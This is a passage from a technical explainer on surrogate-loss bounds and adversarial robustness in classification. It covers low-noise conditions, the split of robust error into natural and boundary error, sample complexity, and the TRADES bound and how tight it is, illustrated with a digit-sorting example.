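Low noise can also make the excess error fall faster as the number of training examples, n, grows. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, showed that it can fall at rates approaching 1/n, depending on the noise and on the complexity of the candidate classifiers. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) describes how to obtain fast rates by combining a low-noise conversion bound with a fast rate for the surrogate risk. For example, if S falls like 1/n, the bound on the excess error falls like n^(−2/3) when q = 1, instead of n^(−1/2).

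The conversion bound for the hinge loss is already linear, and *Regularized ERM on random subspaces* (2022) notes that low noise cannot improve it. But low noise limits the variance of the hinge loss relative to its excess risk, which can make the surrogate risk fall faster.

### Bounds for the model family in use

An H-consistency bound compares a model with the best one in a chosen family H, such as linear models or neural networks of a given size, instead of with the best of all functions. Let E_H be the model's error minus the lowest error in the family, and S_H its surrogate risk minus the lowest surrogate risk in the family. For common convex losses, Zhong's bounds have the form

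ψ_H(E_H + M₀₁) ≤ S_H + M_φ

where ψ_H is a version of the ψ-transform for the family. M₀₁ and M_φ are the minimisability gaps for the 0-1 loss and the surrogate. A minimisability gap is the lowest average loss that a single model in the family can reach, minus the average one would get by choosing the best model in the family separately for each input.

The extra term appears in the digits example where 1% of the 10 mm strokes are ones. The family consists of the scores x − t, where t is the threshold. If t could be chosen separately for each length, the lowest average exponential loss would be 0.16. The best single threshold, 5.4 mm, has an average exponential loss of 0.60, so M_φ = 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44. For the 0-1 loss, a single threshold of 3 mm gives the best prediction at every length, so M₀₁ = 0.

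A machine trained to the 5.4 mm threshold has S_H = 0, but its error is 2 points above the lowest in the family. The bound permits an excess of up to 83 points here, because M_φ, the minimisability gap, remains on the right-hand side. Zhong describes this gap as a property of the family and the data that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise. It is zero when the family contains every function, but when it is large and the loss is curved, the guarantee can be very weak.

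The family can also change how much excess surrogate risk a wrong prediction adds. Zhong derives ψ_H for linear models whose constant term is between −B and B. At an input of zero, the score is just the constant term. If B = 0.5, the best available score lowers the conditional hinge risk only half as far below 1 as a score of 1 would. A wrong prediction there can therefore add half as much excess hinge risk, so E_H + M₀₁ can reach 2 points instead of 1 when S_H + M_φ = 0.01. For the exponential loss at η = 0.57, the best score is only 0.14, so this limit makes no difference.

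### Noise relative to the model

Tsybakov's condition counts every input with an uncertain label, even if every model in the family agrees with the Bayes classifier on it. In *Beyond Tsybakov*, Mohri and Zhong (2025) propose a condition called model margin noise, which leaves out inputs where no model disagrees with the Bayes classifier. The model margin is the probability of the Bayes classifier's label minus the probability of the label the model predicts. With two classes, it is zero where the model agrees with the Bayes classifier and |2η − 1| where it disagrees. The condition requires that, for every model in the family, the share of inputs with a model margin above 0 and at most u is no more than C·u^q.

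Tsybakov's condition implies this one and gives the same exponents. Both the 2024 and 2025 versions of the result assume that the best model in the family achieves the Bayes error.

Mohri and Zhong show that their condition can hold when Tsybakov's fails. In one case of their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η = 1/2 + x³/4. Many inputs have η close to 1/2, so Tsybakov's condition holds only for q up to 1/3. If the family contains only one model, which always predicts the positive label, that model is the Bayes classifier. The model margin is then zero everywhere, so their condition holds for every q.

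A family with one model leaves nothing to learn. If it also contained a model that always predicts the negative label, that model's margin would be |2η − 1| at every input, and the condition would again hold only for q up to 1/3. The same happens in any two-class family that contains both the Bayes classifier and its opposite. Linear models and neural networks can usually reverse the sign of their scores, so a family of them that contains the Bayes classifier usually contains its opposite too. The new condition is then no weaker than Tsybakov's, except that it ignores exact ties, which add nothing to the excess error. The new condition can help with families that exclude such bad classifiers.

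Another bound in the same paper requires no noise condition. For the truncated quadratic loss and a family with no minimisability gaps, it is E_H ≤ √(p·S_H), where p is again the share of inputs on which the model disagrees with the Bayes classifier. If p is 4% and S_H is 0.01, the excess error is at most 2 points, compared with 10 points when p is unrestricted. Mohri and Zhong argue that a model-dependent constant is better suited to model selection. But calculating p requires knowing the Bayes classifier.

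### Distance from the boundary

The common claim that crowding near the decision boundary widens the gap between surrogate risk and classification error holds for examples with uncertain labels when the loss is curved at zero margin. Being close to the boundary is not enough, because these bounds depend on η, the frequency of each input and the models' scores, not on the distance between inputs.

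For example, the post office could record the logarithm of each stroke length instead of the length. This would change the distances between digits, but a classifier that gave every digit the same score as before would have the same error and the same surrogate risk. Distance matters only indirectly. If η changes smoothly, having many inputs close to the Bayes classifier's boundary raises C or lowers q in Tsybakov's condition.

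The sevens with a 7 mm stroke are close to the 6.5 mm threshold, but their labels are certain, so a classifier with an excess exponential risk of 0.01 could not misclassify them. The classifier labels them correctly but with a low score, so having many such digits raises the surrogate risk and the robust error without raising the natural error.

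## Why examples close to the learned boundary raise robust error

Zhang and colleagues define boundary error as the probability that a classifier classifies an unperturbed input correctly but some point within ε of that input has a score of zero or of the opposite sign. With the threshold at 6.5 mm, the digit-sorting machine has a boundary error of 20 points, all from the sevens with a 7 mm stroke.

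Robust error always equals natural error plus boundary error, because every input falls into one of three cases:

- The classifier gets the unmodified input wrong. The input adds to the natural error, and also to the robust error, because it lies in its own perturbation ball. It adds nothing to the boundary error, which counts only correct predictions.
- The classifier gets the unmodified input right but some other point in the ball wrong. The input adds to the boundary error and the robust error.
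- The classifier gets every point in the ball right. The input adds to none of the three.

The boundary error depends on where the classifier puts its boundary as well as on the data. For the digit-sorting machine with ε = 0.8 mm, the errors are:

| Threshold | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 4% | 40% | 44% |
| 3 mm | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 3.5 mm | 4% | 6% | 10% |
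| 5.5 mm | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 6.5 mm | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| 7.5 mm | 26% | 0% | 26% |

Moving the threshold from 3 mm to 1.5 mm changes no prediction on an unmodified digit but multiplies the robust error by 11. With the threshold at 3.5 mm, the digits with a 4 mm stroke are label-uncertain and close enough to the boundary for a perturbation to move them across it. Only the sevens among them add to the boundary error, since the machine already misclassifies the ones. With the threshold at 7.5 mm, the boundary error is zero, but only because the 7 mm sevens now fall below the threshold and count as natural errors.

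The decomposition holds for every classifier, so it cannot explain why a trained network's boundary runs close to its data. The classes may lie so close together that any boundary separating them must pass near some examples, or training may fail to find a better boundary.

### When opposite classes are within reach of each other

Zhang and colleagues give an example of the first kind. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate on intervals of length ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on for ten intervals.

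| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, which follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant classifier, always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can always change its prediction because every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label. The constant classifier has no decision boundary, so an attacker cannot change its prediction, but it is wrong on half the inputs.

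No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. An attacker can move both the negative input 0.24 and the positive input 0.34 to 0.29, where the classifier must give them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Every negative input x pairs with the positive input x + 0.1 in the same way, so at least half of all inputs count towards the robust error.

The argument applies to any two inputs with different labels that are at most 2ε apart, because their perturbation balls then share a point. The increase in robust error depends on how many such pairs there are. With the same ten stripes but ε = 0.005, only 9% of inputs would lie within ε of an edge, so the Bayes classifier's robust error would be 9%.

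Even a simple boundary can pass close to almost every input in high dimensions. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares two problems in which each input consists of d numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label depends on whether the first number is above 1/2 in one problem, and on whether the sum of all d numbers is above d/2 in the other. A reversible transformation turns one problem into the other, so the Bayes error is zero in both. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of about 6% in the first problem. In the second, the paper's bound gives a robust error of at least 92%, because an attacker who changes every number by 8/255 in the same direction shifts the sum by about 96, while the standard deviation of the sum is only 16.

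### How far apart real classes are

Real images are spread unevenly through the space of possible pixel values. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each image is from the nearest training image with a different label. They used the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference in any single pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance in each data set. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs in nine broad classes.

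| Data set | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | 2ε, for the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, so perturbation balls around examples with different labels don't overlap. The margin is narrowest for SVHN. MNIST would meet this condition even with ε = 0.3, the larger radius for which Ding and colleagues quote results.

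Yang and colleagues removed a few images before calculating these figures. They removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training examples because one image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two others are very noisy. No classifier can get both copies of an image right when their labels differ, even when ε is zero.

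When the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right and withstands any change smaller than r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image of a seven that moves by less than r is still less than r from the sevens, and it is more than r from the ones because it started at least 2r away from them. Yang and colleagues also showed that ordinary network architectures can represent such a classifier. They included the test images in training because they were testing what a network can represent, not what it can learn from the training images alone. Their CIFAR-10 network then classified 100% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack.

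However, much of the measured distance has little to do with the classes. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was still 0.125, about twice 2ε. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. Two different photographs nearly always have at least one pixel that differs by more than 2ε, whatever they show. On SVHN, random labels reduced the smallest distance to 0.012, well below 2ε.

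The measurements therefore show that a robust classifier exists for the images in these collections, but not that all the images the collections could have included are separated too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare if the test sets contain none. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, reports that researchers have no standard way to measure class separation in a given data set.

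### Why separated classes can still be hard to learn

Yang and colleagues also trained networks without the test images. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies, measured with a ten-step PGD attack, give the following errors:

| Training | Images | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Test | 6.2% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial | Training | 0.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
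| Adversarial | Test | 16.5% | 40.0% | 56.5% |

The ordinary network has the same errors on its training images as the Bayes classifier has on the stripes. But the training images are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, so the boundary does not have to run so close to them. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from most of the training images, but 40% of the test images are still boundary examples.

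Robust learning is harder partly because the classifier has to be right throughout a ball around each example, not just at the example itself, so its boundary has to fit between the balls. Suppose the post office records two measurements for each digit, in millimetres, and an attacker can change each by up to 1 mm. Two ones are at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and a seven is at (3, 1). A straight line can separate these three points. But the attacker can move the seven to (2, 2), halfway between the ones, and no straight line can have both ones on one side and (2, 2) on the other. A robust classifier still exists because the three perturbation balls do not overlap, but its boundary has to bend around the seven.

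Narrow gaps also require the score to change quickly. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) explains this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function per unit of distance. If two training points of different classes are very close, a classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant near them. For example, a score that goes from +1 to −1 between the two closest SVHN images with different labels must fall by at least 21 per unit of distance, compared with about 9 for CIFAR-10.

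### How many examples robust learning needs

A decision boundary that stays far from the training images can still pass close to new ones, and learning one that stays far from both can take much more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that more data is needed in a simple model with two equally common classes. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, centred at θ for one class and −θ for the other. The length of θ is √d, so each coordinate is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4).

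One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with a natural error of at most 1%. For robust error under ℓ∞, the answer depends on ε:

- averaging about ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%, provided ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4;
- with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm has an expected robust error much below 1/2, which is what a constant classifier achieves.

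Both statements omit constant factors. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly as √d, even though one example is always enough for natural error.

A numerical example shows where the √d comes from. Let d be 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 5. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight and adds the results. If the weights come from a single example, each is a signal of size 1 plus noise of size 5. On a new input, the signals add up to about 10,000 in favor of the correct class, while the noise mostly cancels and contributes about 2,600. But an attacker can choose the direction of each change based on the sign of its weight, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. This is about 10,200, roughly the whole score, so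 the robust error is about 1/2.

Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in each weight to about 1.6. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 3,800, and the classifier is almost always still correct. In general, averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack fails once ε times this noise is below about 1, which requires n of about ε²σ², or ε²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4).

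How many more examples robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs no more examples for robust error than for natural error. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The extra examples may not need labels, either. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, in the Gaussian model, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice for robust learning.

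The two Gaussian classes overlap, which may seem to explain the difficulty. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, therefore studied classes that some linear classifier separates with no robust error at all. They also assumed that the gap between the classes is not too small compared with the overall spread of the data. They compared the expected errors after training on n examples:

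| Goal | Room between the classes | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Low natural error | Enough for zero robust error at radius r | At most of order 1/n |
| Low robust error at radius r | Enough for zero robust error at radius r | At least of order d/n in the worst case, for any algorithm |
| Low robust error at radius r | Enough for zero robust error at the larger radius r + γ | At most of order 1/(γ²n) |

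When the classes are only just far enough apart for the boundary to stay r away from every input, a slight tilt in any of the d dimensions brings it within r of some inputs. The learner needs enough examples close to the gap to rule out these tilts. With extra room γ, small tilts are harmless and the number of examples needed no longer depends on d. These rates apply to linear classifiers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend only the one that doesn't depend on d to a family of non-linear classifiers.

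For unrestricted classifiers, the number of training examples needed for robust learning can be exponential in the input dimension d. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct inputs with d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier therefore has to use the large features, which determine the label through a random table with one entry for every combination. With d = 27, the table has about 67 million entries. A million examples cover at most 1.5% of them, so the average robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is below 51%.

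Photographs have far more structure than a random table, but Prach and Lampert found a milder form of the same problem in CIFAR-10. When they projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between them, networks could still classify them accurately. Ordinary classifiers can use this information, but robust ones cannot, because a small perturbation can erase it. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger training sets consistently improved robust performance. Schmidt and colleagues likewise found that as they added training data on SVHN, robust accuracy kept improving well after natural accuracy had stopped.

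### How the boundary moves during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the average distance from 1,000 images to the boundary after every pass through the training data. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it. The attack may miss the nearest crossing, so it can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it.

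In ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average distance from the images to the decision boundary jumped after the first pass and then fell. It kept falling late in training, when the error was already low, and was about the same for training and test images. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images, which were already closer to it than the others. When the boundary reaches these images and the network starts to classify them correctly, they are still very close to it.

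Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half of each training batch with images perturbed by PGD. The average distance to the boundary fell much less on Fashion-MNIST than it had under ordinary training, and on MNIST it rose slightly, to nearly twice its value under ordinary training. The networks had the same architecture in both cases, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why ordinary training brings the boundary so close. The published plots cover only these two simple data sets.

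An average can hide the boundary moving away from some images and toward others. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) calculated how fast the boundary moves relative to each image. They used the FAB attack to find the nearest boundary point, then measured how quickly a training step raises the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class at that point. Dividing that rate by how steeply the lead changes with the input gives the speed at which the boundary moves away from the image.

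Xu and colleagues applied one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images to two partly trained networks, one from ordinary training with no robust accuracy and one from adversarial training with 42% robust accuracy. Among correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, the step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of the images in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though these images were in the batch. This shows that adversarial training can protect some boundary examples at the expense of others, although a single step does not show where the boundary ends up. In response, they proposed a training method that prioritizes the images closest to the boundary.

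## The bound behind TRADES and how tight it is

Gradient descent cannot reduce natural error or boundary error directly, so Zhang and colleagues derived an upper bound that replaces both with surrogate losses. Their training method, TRADES, is based on this bound and minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for predictions that change within the perturbation ball.

The bound is Theorem 3.1 of their paper and applies to two classes:

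R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R\*_φ) + average of [ max over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x′)f(x)/λ) ]

- R_rob(f) is the robust error, and R\*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach.
- R_φ(f) − R\*_φ is the excess surrogate risk on unmodified inputs. The inverse of the ψ-transform, ψ⁻¹, converts it into the largest excess error it allows.
- The last term is the penalty. The product f(x′)f(x) is negative when the classifier gives x′ and x different labels, and λ can be any positive number.

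### The proof in four steps

With the threshold at 3.5 mm, the hinge loss, ε = 0.8 mm and λ = 1, the digit-sorting machine has a robust error of 10%. The lowest natural error is 4%, so the left side of the bound is 6 percentage points.

1. Split the left side into excess natural error and boundary error. This step is exact, and here it gives 0 + 6 points.
2. Bound the excess natural error through ψ. The average hinge loss is 0.09 and its minimum is 0.08, which allows an excess error of 1 point. The total rises to 7 points.
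3. Count every input within ε of the boundary, whether or not the classifier gets it right. The boundary error included only the sevens with a 4 mm stroke. The ones of that length, 4% of all digits, now count as well, and the total is 11 points.
4. Replace the count with φ. A 4 mm digit has a score of 0.5, which an attacker can lower to −0.3. The product is −0.15 and its hinge loss is 1.15, so these digits add 11.5 points instead of 10. For all other lengths the product stays above 1 and the hinge loss is zero. The final bound is 12.5 points, about twice the quantity it bounds.

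Each assumption in the theorem supports one of these steps. Calibration makes ψ(θ) positive whenever θ is positive, and without it ψ⁻¹ could not turn a small excess surrogate risk into a small excess error. In step 4, φ must be at least 1 for an input whose prediction a perturbation can change, and at least 0 for any other input. The second requirement holds because φ is never negative, and the first relies on the condition φ(0) ≥ 1. The logistic loss with natural logarithms equals only 0.69 at zero, so it must be divided by log 2 to meet this condition. Dividing the product by λ does not change its sign, so the bound holds for every positive λ.

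Step 4 also needs φ to be at least 1 at every negative value. This follows from φ(0) ≥ 1 if φ never increases with the margin, which holds for all the losses Zhang and colleagues list, or if φ is convex and calibrated. A non-convex calibrated loss could fall below 1 at some negative value, and the step could then fail for a discontinuous score function.

### What inputs near the boundary really cost

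Zhang and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the left side, which shows how much step 3 loosens the bound. An input more than ε from the boundary adds |2η − 1| to the left side when the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, and nothing otherwise. If an input is within ε of the boundary, an attacker can make the prediction wrong whichever label the input has, so the robust error there is 1. The Bayes classifier's natural error there is the probability of the less likely label, so the input adds the probability of the more likely one.

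The table compares this with what the same input adds after step 3, using the exact excess natural error instead of its bound through ψ.

| Input within ε of the boundary | Actual contribution | Contribution after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain label, right prediction | 1 | 1 |
| η = 0.6, predicts the more likely label | 0.6 | 1 |
| η = 0.6, predicts the less likely label | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Certain label, wrong prediction | 1 | 2 |

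The wrong prediction in the last row counts once as a natural error and again as an input near the boundary. Step 3 is exact only for the first row, a boundary example whose label is certain. Whenever the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier near the boundary, step 3 exactly doubles the input's contribution, from (1 + |2η − 1|)/2 to 1 + |2η − 1|. No input's contribution more than doubles, so the total at most doubles.

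*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) avoids this loss by counting a changed prediction only if the new prediction is wrong. With two classes, a prediction that changes to a wrong one must have been right before, so the paper's expression equals the robust error exactly. In the example, the expression leaves out the 4 mm cases, which the attacker can only move to the correct side. The equality no longer holds once smooth functions replace the counts for training.

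Step 4 can give away much more than step 3, depending on λ. With the threshold still at 3.5 mm, the penalty is:

| λ | From the 4 mm digits | From all other digits | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 points | 0 | 25 points |
| 1 | 11.5 points | 0 | 11.5 points |
| 4.25 | 10.4 points | 0 | 10.4 points |
| 10 | 10.2 points | 24.1 points | 34.3 points |

A small λ magnifies every product, which removes the penalty on inputs whose prediction no perturbation can change but raises it on those that can cross the boundary. A large λ shrinks every product towards zero, where the hinge loss is 1, so even digits far from the boundary receive a penalty. The best value here is 4.25, and it depends on the classifier's scores. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the penalty as dividing λ by four.

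Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, offer a different bound, which adds the ordinary loss to the loss on a perturbed input. When a perturbation causes a mistake, they use the mildest such mistake instead of the worst. They describe their bound as tighter than the one behind TRADES, but their formula for TRADES compares the perturbed prediction with the true label, not with the prediction on the unmodified input as the TRADES penalty does. On the digits, with the threshold at 3.5 mm and the hinge loss, their bound on the robust error is at least 19%, while Theorem 3.1 with λ = 1 gives 4% + 12.5% = 16.5%.

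### Measuring from the lowest natural error

The left side of the bound subtracts the lowest natural error, although the aim is a low robust error. This makes no difference when the bound is small, because robust error is never below natural error. A classifier whose robust error is within 2 points of the lowest natural error is therefore also within 2 points of the lowest robust error. For example, with the threshold at 2.5 mm and λ = 1, the excess hinge risk is 0.02 and the penalty is zero. The machine's robust error is then at most 6%, and no classifier can get below 4%.

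The bound becomes uninformative when the lowest robust error is well above the lowest natural error, because it can never be smaller than the difference between them. On the alternating stripes, the lowest natural error is 0 and the lowest robust error is 1/2, so the bound is at least 1/2 for every classifier. With the hinge loss it does not even separate the best classifier from the worst:

- The constant classifier with a score of 1 has a robust error of 1/2, the lowest possible. Its average hinge loss is 1, because it is wrong on half the inputs and each mistake costs 2. A small λ makes its penalty zero, so the bound is 1.
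- The Bayes classifier with scores of +1 and −1 has a robust error of 1. Its hinge loss is zero and its penalty is 1 + 1/λ, so the bound is just above 1 when λ is large.

Frank instead measures how far a classifier's robust error is above the lowest possible robust error, which removes this floor. She claims to be the first to prove such bounds for the surrogate risks most common in adversarial training, and leaves open whether they are the best possible.

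Zhang and colleagues call their theorem a formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples, arguing that much of the data lies near the decision boundary. An upper bound on the robust error cannot establish this, because the actual error could be far lower. The exact decomposition in step 1 does support the claim.

The TRADES paper also shows that, under certain distributions, some data must lie near the decision boundary. Suppose the inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the classifier labels half of the inputs positive. For small ε, the fraction of inputs within Euclidean distance ε of the boundary is then at least about 2ε, and a flat boundary through the centre achieves this minimum. With ε = 0.05, the minimum is about 10% of the data.

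### What the tightness theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible one that holds for all distributions and all classifiers. The basis for this is Theorem 3.2, which requires φ to approach zero as the margin grows. It states that for any θ between 0 and 1, there are a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the left side of Theorem 3.1 equals θ and

excess surrogate risk ≤ ψ(θ − penalty) + ξ

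where ξ is as small as one likes. Theorem 3.1, rearranged, says that the excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(θ − penalty). The two sides therefore almost meet in this case.

The proof places all the data at two inputs where the positive label is at least as likely as the negative one, and uses a classifier whose score is negative everywhere. For a simpler version with one input, suppose every digit has a 4 mm stroke, with η = 0.6, and the machine gives every possible length a score of −0.001.

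1. The machine labels every digit a one and is wrong on 60% of them. The lowest natural error is 40%, so the left side is 20 points.
2. The score never changes sign, so there is no decision boundary. The boundary error is zero.
3. The average hinge loss is 1.0002 and its minimum is 0.8. The excess of 0.2002 allows 20.02 points of excess error.
4. The product f(x′)f(x) is 0.000001. With λ = 0.000001, the hinge loss of f(x′)f(x)/λ is zero, so the penalty disappears.

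The bound is 20.02 points, and the actual value is 20. The original proof needs its second input only for losses where H⁻ − H is not a convex function of |2η − 1|.

This construction shows that no smaller function can replace ψ⁻¹ in the theorem. Bartlett and colleagues had already proved this for natural error, and the robust problem reduces to theirs when the boundary error and the penalty are both zero. The proof does not show whether the penalty is a good measure of boundary error.

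The penalty can also be tight. Suppose every label is certain and every input has a margin of 1, but somewhere in each perturbation ball the score falls to 0.001 on the wrong side of zero. The robust error is then 1, all of it boundary error. The ordinary hinge loss is zero and the penalty with λ = 1 is 1.001, so the bound is almost exact.

In both examples, the distribution, the classifier and λ are chosen together to make the bound tight. The examples do not show how tight it is for a particular data set and a trained network, where the scores and λ may be poorly matched. They also do not show that the classifier with the lowest bound has the lowest robust error.

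### The test on MNIST

To check the bound, Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate handwritten 1s from 3s in MNIST. They used the hinge loss, for which ψ⁻¹ is the identity, and set ε to 0.1. An ordinary network made no errors on the test images and had a hinge loss of zero, so they took both R\*_nat and R\*_φ to be zero. The left side of the theorem is then the robust error.

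They reported the robust accuracy, the hinge loss and the gap between the two sides. Adding the gap to the robust error gives the bound:

| λ | Robust error | Average hinge loss | Gap | Bound | Bound ÷ robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 0.0007 | 0.0067 | 1.24% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.59% | 0.0004 | 0.0059 | 1.18% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 0.0004 | 0.0068 | 1.31% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.66% | 0.0003 | 0.0059 | 1.25% | 1.9 |

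The bound is about twice the robust error, because the gap between them is about as large as the robust error itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the small gaps that the bound is tight, but if the same ratio held on a problem with a robust error of 40%, the bound would be 80%.

Step 4, which replaces the count of inputs near the boundary with the hinge loss, accounts for at least 90% of the gap in every row. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the slack from steps 2 and 3 together cannot exceed the average hinge loss, which is at most 0.0007.

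*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) points out that the penalty has to be approximated numerically in practice. Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD, so their figures for the right side of the bound could be too low.

### From the bound to the training objective

For two classes, TRADES minimises

average of [ φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

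The first part rewards correct predictions on unmodified inputs. The penalty, which does not use the label, discourages the prediction from changing at nearby inputs. On the digits, with the hinge loss and λ = 1, this objective puts the threshold at about 2.5 mm, halfway between the 1 mm and 4 mm strokes. Ordinary training puts it at 3 mm and adversarial training at 2.8 mm. All three thresholds have a robust error of 4% when ε is 0.8 mm.

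The objective leaves out R\*_φ, a constant that does not affect the minimum, and ψ⁻¹. Zhang and colleagues say they left out ψ⁻¹ to keep the implementation simple. They rely on λ to roughly reflect the effect of ψ⁻¹, the balance between natural and boundary error, and the quality of the surrogate for boundary error.

For the hinge loss, leaving out ψ⁻¹ changes nothing. For a curved loss, no fixed λ can replace it, because the slope of ψ⁻¹ changes during training. With the base-2 logistic loss, a small reduction in surrogate risk lowers the bound on excess natural error by about 6 times that reduction when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, and by about 59 times when it is 0.0001. Minimizing the theorem's bound would therefore put increasing weight on the ordinary loss as that loss approached its minimum, whereas the TRADES objective keeps the weight at 1.

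The objective can also be justified more simply, without ψ or calibration. If φ is never below the 0-1 loss, the first part is at least the natural error and the penalty is at least the boundary error, so their sum is at least the robust error. Yang, Kong and Kim state the TRADES bound in this form. With the hinge loss, this bound is looser than Theorem 3.1 whenever labels are uncertain. At a threshold of 3.5 mm and λ = 1, it limits the robust error to 20.5%, while the theorem limits it to 16.5% and the actual value is 10%. With a curved loss, either bound can be tighter.

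The adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues is also an upper bound on robust error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might not be tight on complex problems, but at the same threshold it is 0.17, closer to the robust error than the TRADES objective is. Which of the two is closer depends on the classifier. With the threshold at 2.5 mm, the robust error is 4%, the TRADES objective is 0.10 with a penalty of zero, and the adversarial training loss is 0.27.

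The bound holds for every λ, but the classifier that training finds depends heavily on the choice of λ. Zhang and colleagues note that on the stripes the objective favours the Bayes classifier when λ is very large and the constant classifier when λ is very small. The table gives the lowest value of the objective for each classifier, using the hinge loss and scores that all have the same magnitude.

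| λ | Constant classifier (robust error 1/2) | Bayes classifier (robust error 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses at a λ of about 2.9. Since R\*_φ is zero on the stripes and ψ⁻¹ is the identity for the hinge loss, these values are also the bounds from Theorem 3.1. At λ = 10, minimising the bound therefore selects the classifier that an attacker can always defeat, rather than the one with the lowest possible robust error.

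With more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy and move λ outside it, so that 1/λ becomes the weight of the penalty. If this weight is below 1, the objective may not be an upper bound on robust error, even with two classes. For example, if a perturbation can take an input's margin from 1 to −0.01, the input has an ordinary hinge loss of 0 and a penalty of 1.01. With a weight of 0.5, it adds only 0.505 to the objective but 1 to the robust error.

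The tightness theorem does not extend to this version either. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a different penalty, describes the relaxation as no longer tight when there are many classes, and as especially poor for problems like ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has a thousand classes. The usual TRADES penalty sums differences between predicted probabilities over every class, and the many classes with tiny probabilities can dominate the sum.

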